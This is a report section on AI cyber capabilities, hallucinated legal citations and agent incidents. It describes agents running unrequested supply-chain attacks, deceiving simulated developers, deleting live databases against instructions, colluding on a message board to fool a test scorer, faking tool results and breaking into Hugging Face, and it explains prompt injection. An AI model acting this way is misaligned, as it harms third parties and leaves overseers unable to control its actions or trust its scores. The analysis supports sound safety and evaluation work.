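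A set-up error made the test easier than AISI intended. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the agents could reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. The result is therefore evidence of what a model can do after someone has got partway into a network, but much weaker evidence that it could break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

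The range also had no security team and no automated system that responded to an intrusion. One Windows protection was off because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. It's unclear whether the network was easier to attack than a typical company's, because it had no real users, cloud services or forgotten old machines, all of which can give an attacker a way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that it may have been more secure than many live networks.

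Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. These statements are compatible because a model that would fail against a well-defended bank could still succeed against a company that installs updates late and has nobody watching for intrusions.

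### From High to Critical

A test result has consequences only if someone has decided in advance what to do about it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protections. Setting these levels beforehand makes it harder for the company to redefine danger once a finished model is ready to sell, though the company still judges for itself whether a model has reached a level.

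OpenAI's ratings of its models' hacking ability rose quickly. In December 2025, it warned that its next models might reach High, the level at which they could help people attack strong systems or break into large organisations. ABP Live's *OpenAI Says Its Next AI Models Could Create ‘High’ Cyber Threats* reports that the score of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. In February 2026, OpenAI took the precaution of treating a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and in September it concluded that the model had reached it.

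OpenAI explains in Astra's system card (a safety document published with a model) that, at the Critical level, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* includes a complete attack on a web browser and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

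The security company Irregular tested Astra separately and found a sharp increase in ability, but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI also rates as Critical, similarly failed to solve the 15 hardest challenges. These limits are consistent with the rating because many well-protected systems are not fully hardened. AISI later said that its Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating for both models, according to Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

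In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on individual challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scored about the same on evasion (52% and 51%). A network with active defenders would test evasion much more than AISI's ranges do, so those ranges may overstate Astra's advantage over Sol in a real attack.

High benchmark scores can also reflect memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the tasks supplied known flaws, their fixes and debugging tools, and the score combined five attempts at each flaw. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI warned the model might have encountered some of the flaws before. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and recalled a different known one.

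A newer test uses flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine that became public between June and August 2026, so models are less likely to have memorised solutions. GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the flaws in 53.5% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%. Because the flaws are already known, the test measures skill at building an attack more than at finding a weakness.

All these scores measure ability without the usual safeguards, which are a separate premise in the argument. The safeguards have improved. According to the British government's release, AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way past a model's rules, but needed several hours with a later generation of models. They still eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Progress has also been uneven. The GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and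 OpenAI adjusted what they refuse.

### Attacks that nobody requested

OpenAI's plans for Astra cover the dangers of malicious users and of unauthorised actions by the model itself. AISI tested for such actions in September 2026, before the model's public release. It put Astra in a simulated security test and recorded whether the model attacked targets outside the scope of its task. The outcome of most concern was a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people install or build on and so can reach all of them.

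Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The percentages for Astra and Sol are consistent with 14 and 3 runs out of 48. If those are the counts, the difference between the two is unlikely to be due to chance. In some runs, Astra used false identities to deceive simulated developers and delivered malicious code to simulated open-source projects.

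The original instructions may simply have been unclear. After AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. This suggests that the clearer wording helped, so part of the 29.2% probably reflects ambiguity.

Astra also often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. The test therefore most closely resembles a company leaving an agent running with nobody available to answer. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, although GPT-5.5 completed no attacks.

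AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. An agent that suspects a simulation might act more freely because nothing is real, or more carefully because evaluators are probably watching. The 29.2% figure is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, because the blocking software was off and earlier incidents had informed the test's design. AISI thinks the model could attempt the same thing outside a simulation, and agents did intrude into real systems that year.

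### Instructions hidden in data

An agent can also do harm by following a stranger's instructions, an attack called prompt injection. It is possible because a model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text in the same context. Suppose the landlord's assistant searches for the Elm Street lease and opens a document in which someone has written that assistants should send every lease to another address. The model receives that sentence in the same form as the landlord's request.

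Ordinary software can often avoid this problem. A well-written database program passes a customer's name separately from the command that stores it, so nothing in the name can run as a command. Developers of language models can label which text comes from the user and which from a tool, and train the model to ignore instructions in the tool's text. This makes the model less likely to obey a hidden instruction but doesn't rule it out, because the model has only learned to treat the two kinds of text differently.

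Researchers test whether agents obey hostile instructions by planting them in the results that tools return. AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, combines 97 tasks, such as handling email or booking travel, with 629 security tests. It measures how often an agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so under attack, and how often it carries out the attacker's goal. All three figures matter because an agent that ignored everything its tools returned would never obey an attacker, but it would also fail tasks that depend on those results.

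A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks is easier to defend against than a person who studies the product and adapts. In July 2025, experts from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found two flaws in the software surrounding the agent. The experts first thought OpenAI's other protections made these flaws useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

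The 50% rate applies to one elaborate attack on a 2025 product, not to agents in general. The experts had to exploit weaknesses in both the model and its harness, which shows why the two need testing together.

Hostile instructions remain dangerous even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed, because attackers can easily copy them. If an agent obeys 1% of hidden instructions and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An attacker who places the same text where 10,000 such agents will read it can expect to hijack about 100 of them.

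The harness can limit the damage more reliably than the model can. If it sends email only to addresses that the landlord has typed or approved, a hijacked model can't email the leases to a stranger. But every limit rules out some legitimate work, and an agent with a shell or a browser has many more ways to send information than one with only an email tool.

### Finding flaws in order to fix them

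Attackers and defenders use the same skill to find weaknesses in a system, and a defender who finds one first can repair it. AISI staff spent two weeks using several leading models to look for configuration errors in a test copy of AISI's own research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. This was a case study without a comparison group, so it can't show how many of the problems the staff would have found without the models.

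The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, offers a more controlled measurement. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and the teams' automated systems had to find and repair them without human help. DARPA reported that in the final, held in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Because the organisers knew where the planted flaws were, they could check both the discoveries and the repairs, but planted flaws may be easier to find than those that programmers have missed for years.

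Newer models have found many more real flaws. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, reports that Mythos has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give technology companies and security agencies time to prepare for such models. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. In November, these flaws were still being reported privately to the systems' makers so that they could fix them.

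The number of flaws found is a poor measure of how much security has improved. An operating system flaw remains exploitable on each machine until its owner installs the patch, and publishing the patch can show attackers where the flaw is. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, which is difficult for companies that have to test each update before installing it.

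Safeguards can also hinder defenders. OpenAI tightened the default limits on the GPT-6.2 models and acknowledged that this restricts some legitimate vulnerability research. It describes the models as less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, despite their greater underlying capability.

Defenders' main advantage may be time. AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A company that offers its best model to trusted defenders first therefore gives them a few months to search their own systems before attackers can run a comparable model without restrictions. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025, so defenders can't count on having as much time with the next generation. The NCSC expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

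## Recorded harm from reliance on models and from deliberate misuse

Courts keep the best public record of harm from trusting a model, because a judge who finds an invented citation often explains in writing how it got into the filing. *Mata v. Avianca*, which a New York federal court decided in June 2023, was the first of these cases to become widely known. The airline Avianca had asked the court to dismiss a man's injury claim. His lawyers had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT, and their reply cited at least six decisions that did not exist.

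When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, he also made them write to their client and to each judge named on a fake opinion, and he based the penalty partly on their refusal to correct the record. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the ruling's statement that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

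Earlier cases drew less attention. In April 2023, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer for filing a fable he had written with ChatGPT. In May, an Australian appeal court found that a man representing himself had relied on fictitious authorities, and suspected he had used a chatbot.

### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started his database of hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025 to find out whether they were a problem in court. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

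The most detailed breakdown comes from Vaquill, a company that sells American legal data. It analysed the database file on 12 October, when 1,492 of the 2,184 cases came from the United States. Of these, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The number of cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

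Few of these cases ended a career. The file records a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyers' cases. Among the cases that led to a payment, the median was $3,000. The largest payment was $110,204, in an Oregon case where lawyers deleted the fake citations but kept the legal arguments that rested on them, which the court called a cover-up.

A false citation enters Charlotin's database only if someone notices it and the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference. The court must also find, or at least imply, that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some cases where a party's use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. He has to learn of each decision through a referral, a targeted search or automated extraction. His coverage is strongest for the United States because court records are easier to get there.

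Other lists use different rules for which cases to count, which makes countries hard to compare. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes both suspected and confirmed cases. An Australian research centre counts 295 Australian cases, 81% involving people who represented themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*. But the centre's list also includes real law that was irrelevant to the case and inaccurate witness statements written with AI.

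None of these lists measures how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from a company that sells software to law firms, divides about 955 documented American cases by the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, and gets about one in 41,000. As Clio acknowledges, the 955 include only errors that someone caught. The 40 million also include every case in which nobody used AI at all. Suppose, purely for illustration, that courts record one in ten of the cases with false citations and that people used AI in 5% of all cases:

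```
cases with false citations:   955 × 10           = 9,550
cases in which AI was used:   40,000,000 × 0.05  = 2,000,000
rate:                         9,550 / 2,000,000  ≈ 1 in 209
```

This rate is about 200 times higher than Clio's, and the database can't show which is closer to the truth. Measuring a rate requires checking filings whether or not anyone has complained about them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of this kind for science, which checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. There doesn't seem to be an equivalent audit of court filings.

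### Are invented citations becoming rarer?

Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. He credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and he thinks hallucinations are not a major problem overall.

Part of the fall is probably due to a delay in finding decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but had only 117 from the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were decisions from earlier quarters, assuming Charlotin removed none. The figures for recent quarters will keep rising as he finds more. Lawyers may also have started checking their citations more carefully, which would reduce the count even if models had stayed the same.

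His explanation has some independent support. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by Nature, which found that new models almost never attribute claims to nonexistent academic sources. The analysis hasn't been peer reviewed. But *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites research in which GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best mid-2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 is a year old, so both findings could be right.

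A model can also cite a real case for something the court never decided. Demir counts 933 such matters among 2,203 in Charlotin's database (42%). These errors are harder to catch, because confirming that the case exists does not reveal them.

To see how such errors arise, Demir gave language models passages from court opinions and asked which of several holdings (the points of law a court decides) the cited case stood for. In 1,670 questions, none of the listed holdings was correct, and the models could answer that none was. Six models still picked a wrong holding in 38 to 86% of these questions. They were mostly cheap models running with little reasoning, so the figures are weak evidence about the best models, but many people without lawyers use cheap ones.

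Judges usually catch false citations, but some have included them in their own orders. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary order by a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent decision, quoted invented legislation and attributed statements to people who did not exist. A law clerk had used an AI tool. In October 2026, an appeal court cancelled a later order in the case and moved the case to another judge.

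### Errors in products sold to lawyers

Legal research companies responded to cases like *Mata* by promoting tools that, like Vincent AI, base their answers on retrieved documents. LexisNexis advertised its linked citations as "100% hallucination-free". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims with more than 200 legal questions that they had publicly registered beforehand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement.

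The products gave hallucinated answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI was at the lower end and answered 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was at the upper end and answered about 42% accurately. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, which gave it more chances to be wrong. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

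Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool reported some decisions as the opposite of what the court had held, and it wrongly reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court cannot do. Some questions deliberately contained false premises or covered law that had changed, so the 17 to 33% error rate does not represent everyday legal work. The researchers ran the tests between March and May 2024, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

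Newer measurements use different tasks. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 states. Westlaw AI answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw AI often reported laws that did not exist, while Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the laws that did exist, according to the official answers.

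The researchers' group had developed a rival tool, STARA, which scored 83%. When they checked its apparent errors, they found that government lawyers had left some laws out of the official answers, and correcting for this raised its score to 92%. They made these corrections mainly for STARA, so the commercial tools may also deserve somewhat higher scores. Westlaw AI was at a further disadvantage because it accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the context.

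Assessing these products fairly also requires a human score for comparison. Vals AI's earlier comparison with lawyers, *VLAIR* (2025), tested three legal products and ChatGPT on 200 research questions. One of the legal products, Alexi, scored 80% for accuracy against the lawyers' 71%, according to its maker's press release on Business Wire. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders did not take part. The lawyers' score shows that people make legal errors too. A court is more likely to notice an invented case than a weak reading of a real one, so court records may make models' errors more visible than people's.

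### Filings by people without lawyers

Even an accurate AI-drafted document takes a judge time to read. A Washington state judge told Law360 (*Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*) that people without lawyers used to file one or two motions and can now file ten in 20 minutes. One document, which she believed a chatbot had written, described the law correctly, but none of it was relevant to the case. Better models may reduce false citations without reducing the time judges spend reading filings.

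People representing themselves filed about 23,000 federal lawsuits a year between 2005 and 2022, then 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, and found that the self-represented share rose from a long-term average of 11% to 16.8%. *The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, reports a similar rise, which remained after adjustment for earlier trends.

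It is much harder to show that AI caused the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy can't prove it from their data. Their best clue is that the increase is concentrated in types of case that use formulaic documents, where one would expect a chatbot to help most, and is absent from more complex ones, where one would expect it to help least. But something else could also have increased the number of formulaic cases.

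Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). This suggests that many people draft with AI, but some of them would have sued anyway, using a template or a friend's help. AI has probably contributed to the rise in lawsuits, but nobody has established by how much.

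More lawsuits are not necessarily a harm, because some people who represent themselves have good claims and could not afford a lawyer. Two unpublished American papers found no apparent change in the low win rate of self-represented people. If that rate stays the same while filings double, the numbers of winners and losers both double. Losers may also have to pay costs. An Australian tribunal ordered a former Aldi employee to pay A$1,230 after he relied on AI-generated arguments for a claim that he should have known would fail.

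### Flaws traced to AI-written software

Software faults rarely come with an official finding on their cause, so researchers have to trace it. Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar, begun in 2025, starts with public lists of known security flaws. The researchers find the change that fixed each flaw, then search the program's history for the earlier change that introduced it. They attribute the flaw to AI if that change carries an AI tool's signature, such as a line naming the tool as co-author.

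The project attributed six newly published flaws to AI in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. These are probably undercounts, since many programmers use AI without leaving a signature. The increase may reflect more AI-written code, or more tools that add a signature, rather than less secure code. A published flaw also may not lead to a breach, because someone may fix it before anyone exploits it.

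Flaws are easier to trace to a model when one tool produces the whole product. In 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for the rival company Replit, examined 1,645 applications that people had built with Lovable, a service that turns written requests into working websites. He found that 170 (about 10%) let outsiders read data that should have been private. This check gives a failure rate, which a list of incidents can't, although applications that people choose to display publicly may not be typical.

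Matt Schlicht, the founder of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, announced that he had not written a single line of its code himself. In February 2026, the security company Wiz reported that the site had exposed about 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of Wiz's warning. Wiz showed that outsiders could reach the data, but not whether any criminal did.

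Other attributions to AI were guesses. When the dating-safety app Tea leaked about 72,000 images in July 2025, many commentators blamed AI-written code. The company said the images came from an old storage system and belonged to people who had joined before February 2024. Few people were building whole applications with AI then. Human programmers have for decades left databases open, and a single breach can't show whether a person would have made the same mistake. These cases show that insecure AI-written code reaches real users, but security benchmarks give better evidence of how often models write it.

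### Espionage and theft

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that attackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got into a small number of them. Anthropic had detected the campaign in September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002.

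Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. It did not explain how it calculated this share. The figure has the same weakness as the share of code that models write, because a hundred routine checks may count for more than one decision about which organisation to attack, though the decision matters more. The model also hampered the operation by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

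Several security specialists doubted the account. Kevin Beaumont and others pointed out that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that defenders normally use to look for the same intruder in their own systems, and that outsiders use to check a claim. Dan Tentler questioned why attackers would get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which gave the attackers' request rate as thousands per second. They had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

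The campaign probably took place, since Anthropic could see the accounts and the story reflected badly on its own product. But the company also benefits from a reputation for powerful models and careful monitoring, and its own statement is the only evidence for the 80 to 90% figure.

The best-documented case of 2026 is probably one that Amazon's security team described in February. A Russian-speaking criminal or small group used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. Amazon had better evidence than a provider's usage records, because the attackers had left their plans, code and data about their victims on a public server. Amazon judged that the attackers had limited skills. They succeeded against poorly protected devices and usually gave up on better-protected ones, which fits the British institute's conclusion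 from its simulated networks that weakly defended systems are the most exposed.

The security company Gambit Security reported that an attacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data, including tax and voter records, from Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved. Several of the agencies denied a breach or said they had found no sign of one, so the extent of the theft is less certain than the attacker's use of Claude.

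None of these investigations could observe the same attackers working without a model. A state-backed group could probably have attacked 30 organisations without a model by using more staff. Amazon thought that the unskilled attackers it investigated would once have needed a larger and more capable team. Their case is therefore stronger evidence that AI made a difference, but it rests on an expert's judgement, with no comparison group to test it.

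These cases also came to light because a company was monitoring its users' accounts or because the attackers were careless. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no records with a provider, and a victim who finds an intruder often can't tell whether a person or a model issued the commands. The public record therefore probably overrepresents attackers who were careless or who used models from companies that monitor and report misuse.

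## Recorded cases of agents acting without authorisation

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's programming agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without his approval, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him the deletion was irreversible, but Lemkin restored the data himself. Replit apologised and began keeping customers' test databases separate from their live ones.

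In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works at Meta on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting them without approval and continued after she told it from her phone to stop, so she ran to the computer it was using and ended it there. According to Yue, her inbox had overfilled the model's context, so the harness shortened the earlier conversation to make room, and her instruction to wait was lost.

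The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a more damaging case. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted a rental platform's live database along with every backup. The outage lasted 30 hours, and customers lost reservations. The OECD's summary is AI-generated, so its account of the cause deserves some caution.

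In all three cases, the agent had access to an account that could delete the data. Lemkin and Yue relied on instructions, which a model can fail to follow or lose from its context. A harness that required a person to approve every deletion would probably have stopped all three agents.

Cases of agents acting without authorisation usually become known because a user complains in public. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about agents, including 622 about destructive actions and 237 about unauthorised access. A language model sorted the complaints and rated 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

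### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the largest known case, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test run by OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known flaw and instructs it to retrieve a flag using only that flaw. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, but it intended every agent to work alone and without internet access.

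The two main accounts of what happened are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. METR attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist with hard tasks and to cooperate with other agents.

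Sources give different start dates because they date different events. Forlini (2026), relaying a conference talk by OpenAI staff, traces the origins to 7 May. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* dates the attack from 8 July, while METR dates the incident from test runs that began on 7 July. OpenAI and METR agree that agents first broke into Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
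|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of an internal server |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers this and takes the server offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up new message boards |
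| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its agents' involvement |

Agents also used other people's Hugging Face accounts on 26 May, while working on an unrelated task. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July intrusion.

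### From a message board to an attack

The agents communicated through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those that posted were a small minority, but it is unclear how many of the others found the board.

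Most of the agents on the board had a task they couldn't solve. According to METR, the benchmark's authors estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, which is 22% of the benchmark. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

```
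198 unsolved tasks:   0.93 / 198 ≈ 0.0047 per task
700 other tasks:      0.07 / 700 = 0.0001 per task
ratio:                0.0047 / 0.0001 ≈ 47
```

The agents worked together on ways to pass without solving their tasks. Within hours, they had found a way to generate the right flag for any task. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained without solving the task. They spent days looking for ways to deceive the check they expected.

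This search led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find the scorer's code or records of earlier test runs. On 11 July, one agent found a way to read data from the company's live systems, and others soon shared the method on the board. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours, more than 90% quickly joined in. About 700 took part in total. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, obtained login details and downloaded four private code repositories.

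At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down but doesn't know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### The apparent motive

OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks they were more interested in how the scorer worked, since many had already decided their tasks had no solution. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 mentioned the scorer, 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier runs, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved. On either account, the agents attacked Hugging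 Face to do better on a test, not to damage the company.

However, the pursuit of higher scores for themselves can't explain everything the agents did. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents. OpenAI's training in cooperation may have carried over to a setting where OpenAI didn't want the agents to cooperate.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. Such objections rarely changed what the agents did. METR's search found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

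Agents faked tool results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 runs that METR examined. All the examples METR found were small tests of ways to fool the automated scorer, and the agents rarely mentioned hiding anything from people in their reasoning.

METR had too much material to read, so it left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These made errors and tended to accept the other agents' view of events. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. The dates and rough numbers of agents are therefore more reliable than the account of the agents' motives.

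### Missed warnings

OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Eight days later, after the agents' activity had crashed the package server, OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of it. The company replaced the server and fixed the flaw, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were working together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

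Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It announced that an autonomous agent system had broken in and said it did not know which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from a different attack, in which agents had broken into OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. Investigators then found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after investigating its break-in, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same intruder. By then, nine days had passed since the break-in at Hugging Face and a week since the company had ended it.

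### Tests with an accidental internet connection

Three other developers disclosed intrusions by their agents between July and September 2026. Someone had set up the tests incorrectly and left them connected to the internet, so the agents did not have to escape from anything.

| Developer | Real systems that agents entered | How the agents got online |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and accounts at other services | They worked around restrictions |
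| Anthropic | Three organisations | Misconfigured test |
| Google | Three companies | Misconfigured test |
| Meta | One company | Misconfigured test |

The security company Irregular was involved in the tests at Anthropic, Google and Meta. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* quotes an Irregular spokesperson as saying that Meta's case involved a fault that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. The three disclosures are therefore weak evidence that developers in general can't set up such tests safely.

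A misconfigured network explains how an agent reached a real company, but not why it attacked the company. In one of Anthropic's tests, the fictional target's name matched a real company's website, so Claude Opus 4.7 may have been roughly following its instructions. This explanation fits Google's case less well. A Gemini model got into three companies with passwords it had guessed or found in public, and it is unclear from public accounts whether the model thought the companies were part of the exercise. Meta's model exploited a flaw in another company's service and then changed the company's internal systems.

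AISI reported a case that fits neither group, because it had deliberately given the agents internet access in some of its hacking tests without saying how they could use it. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 4% to 15%. The agents came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and their actions included an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*).

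### More than 100 organisations

After July, OpenAI searched its records for other cases. On 24 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that on 18 June an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a public portal for Medicare statistics. The portal held only aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal information. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident.

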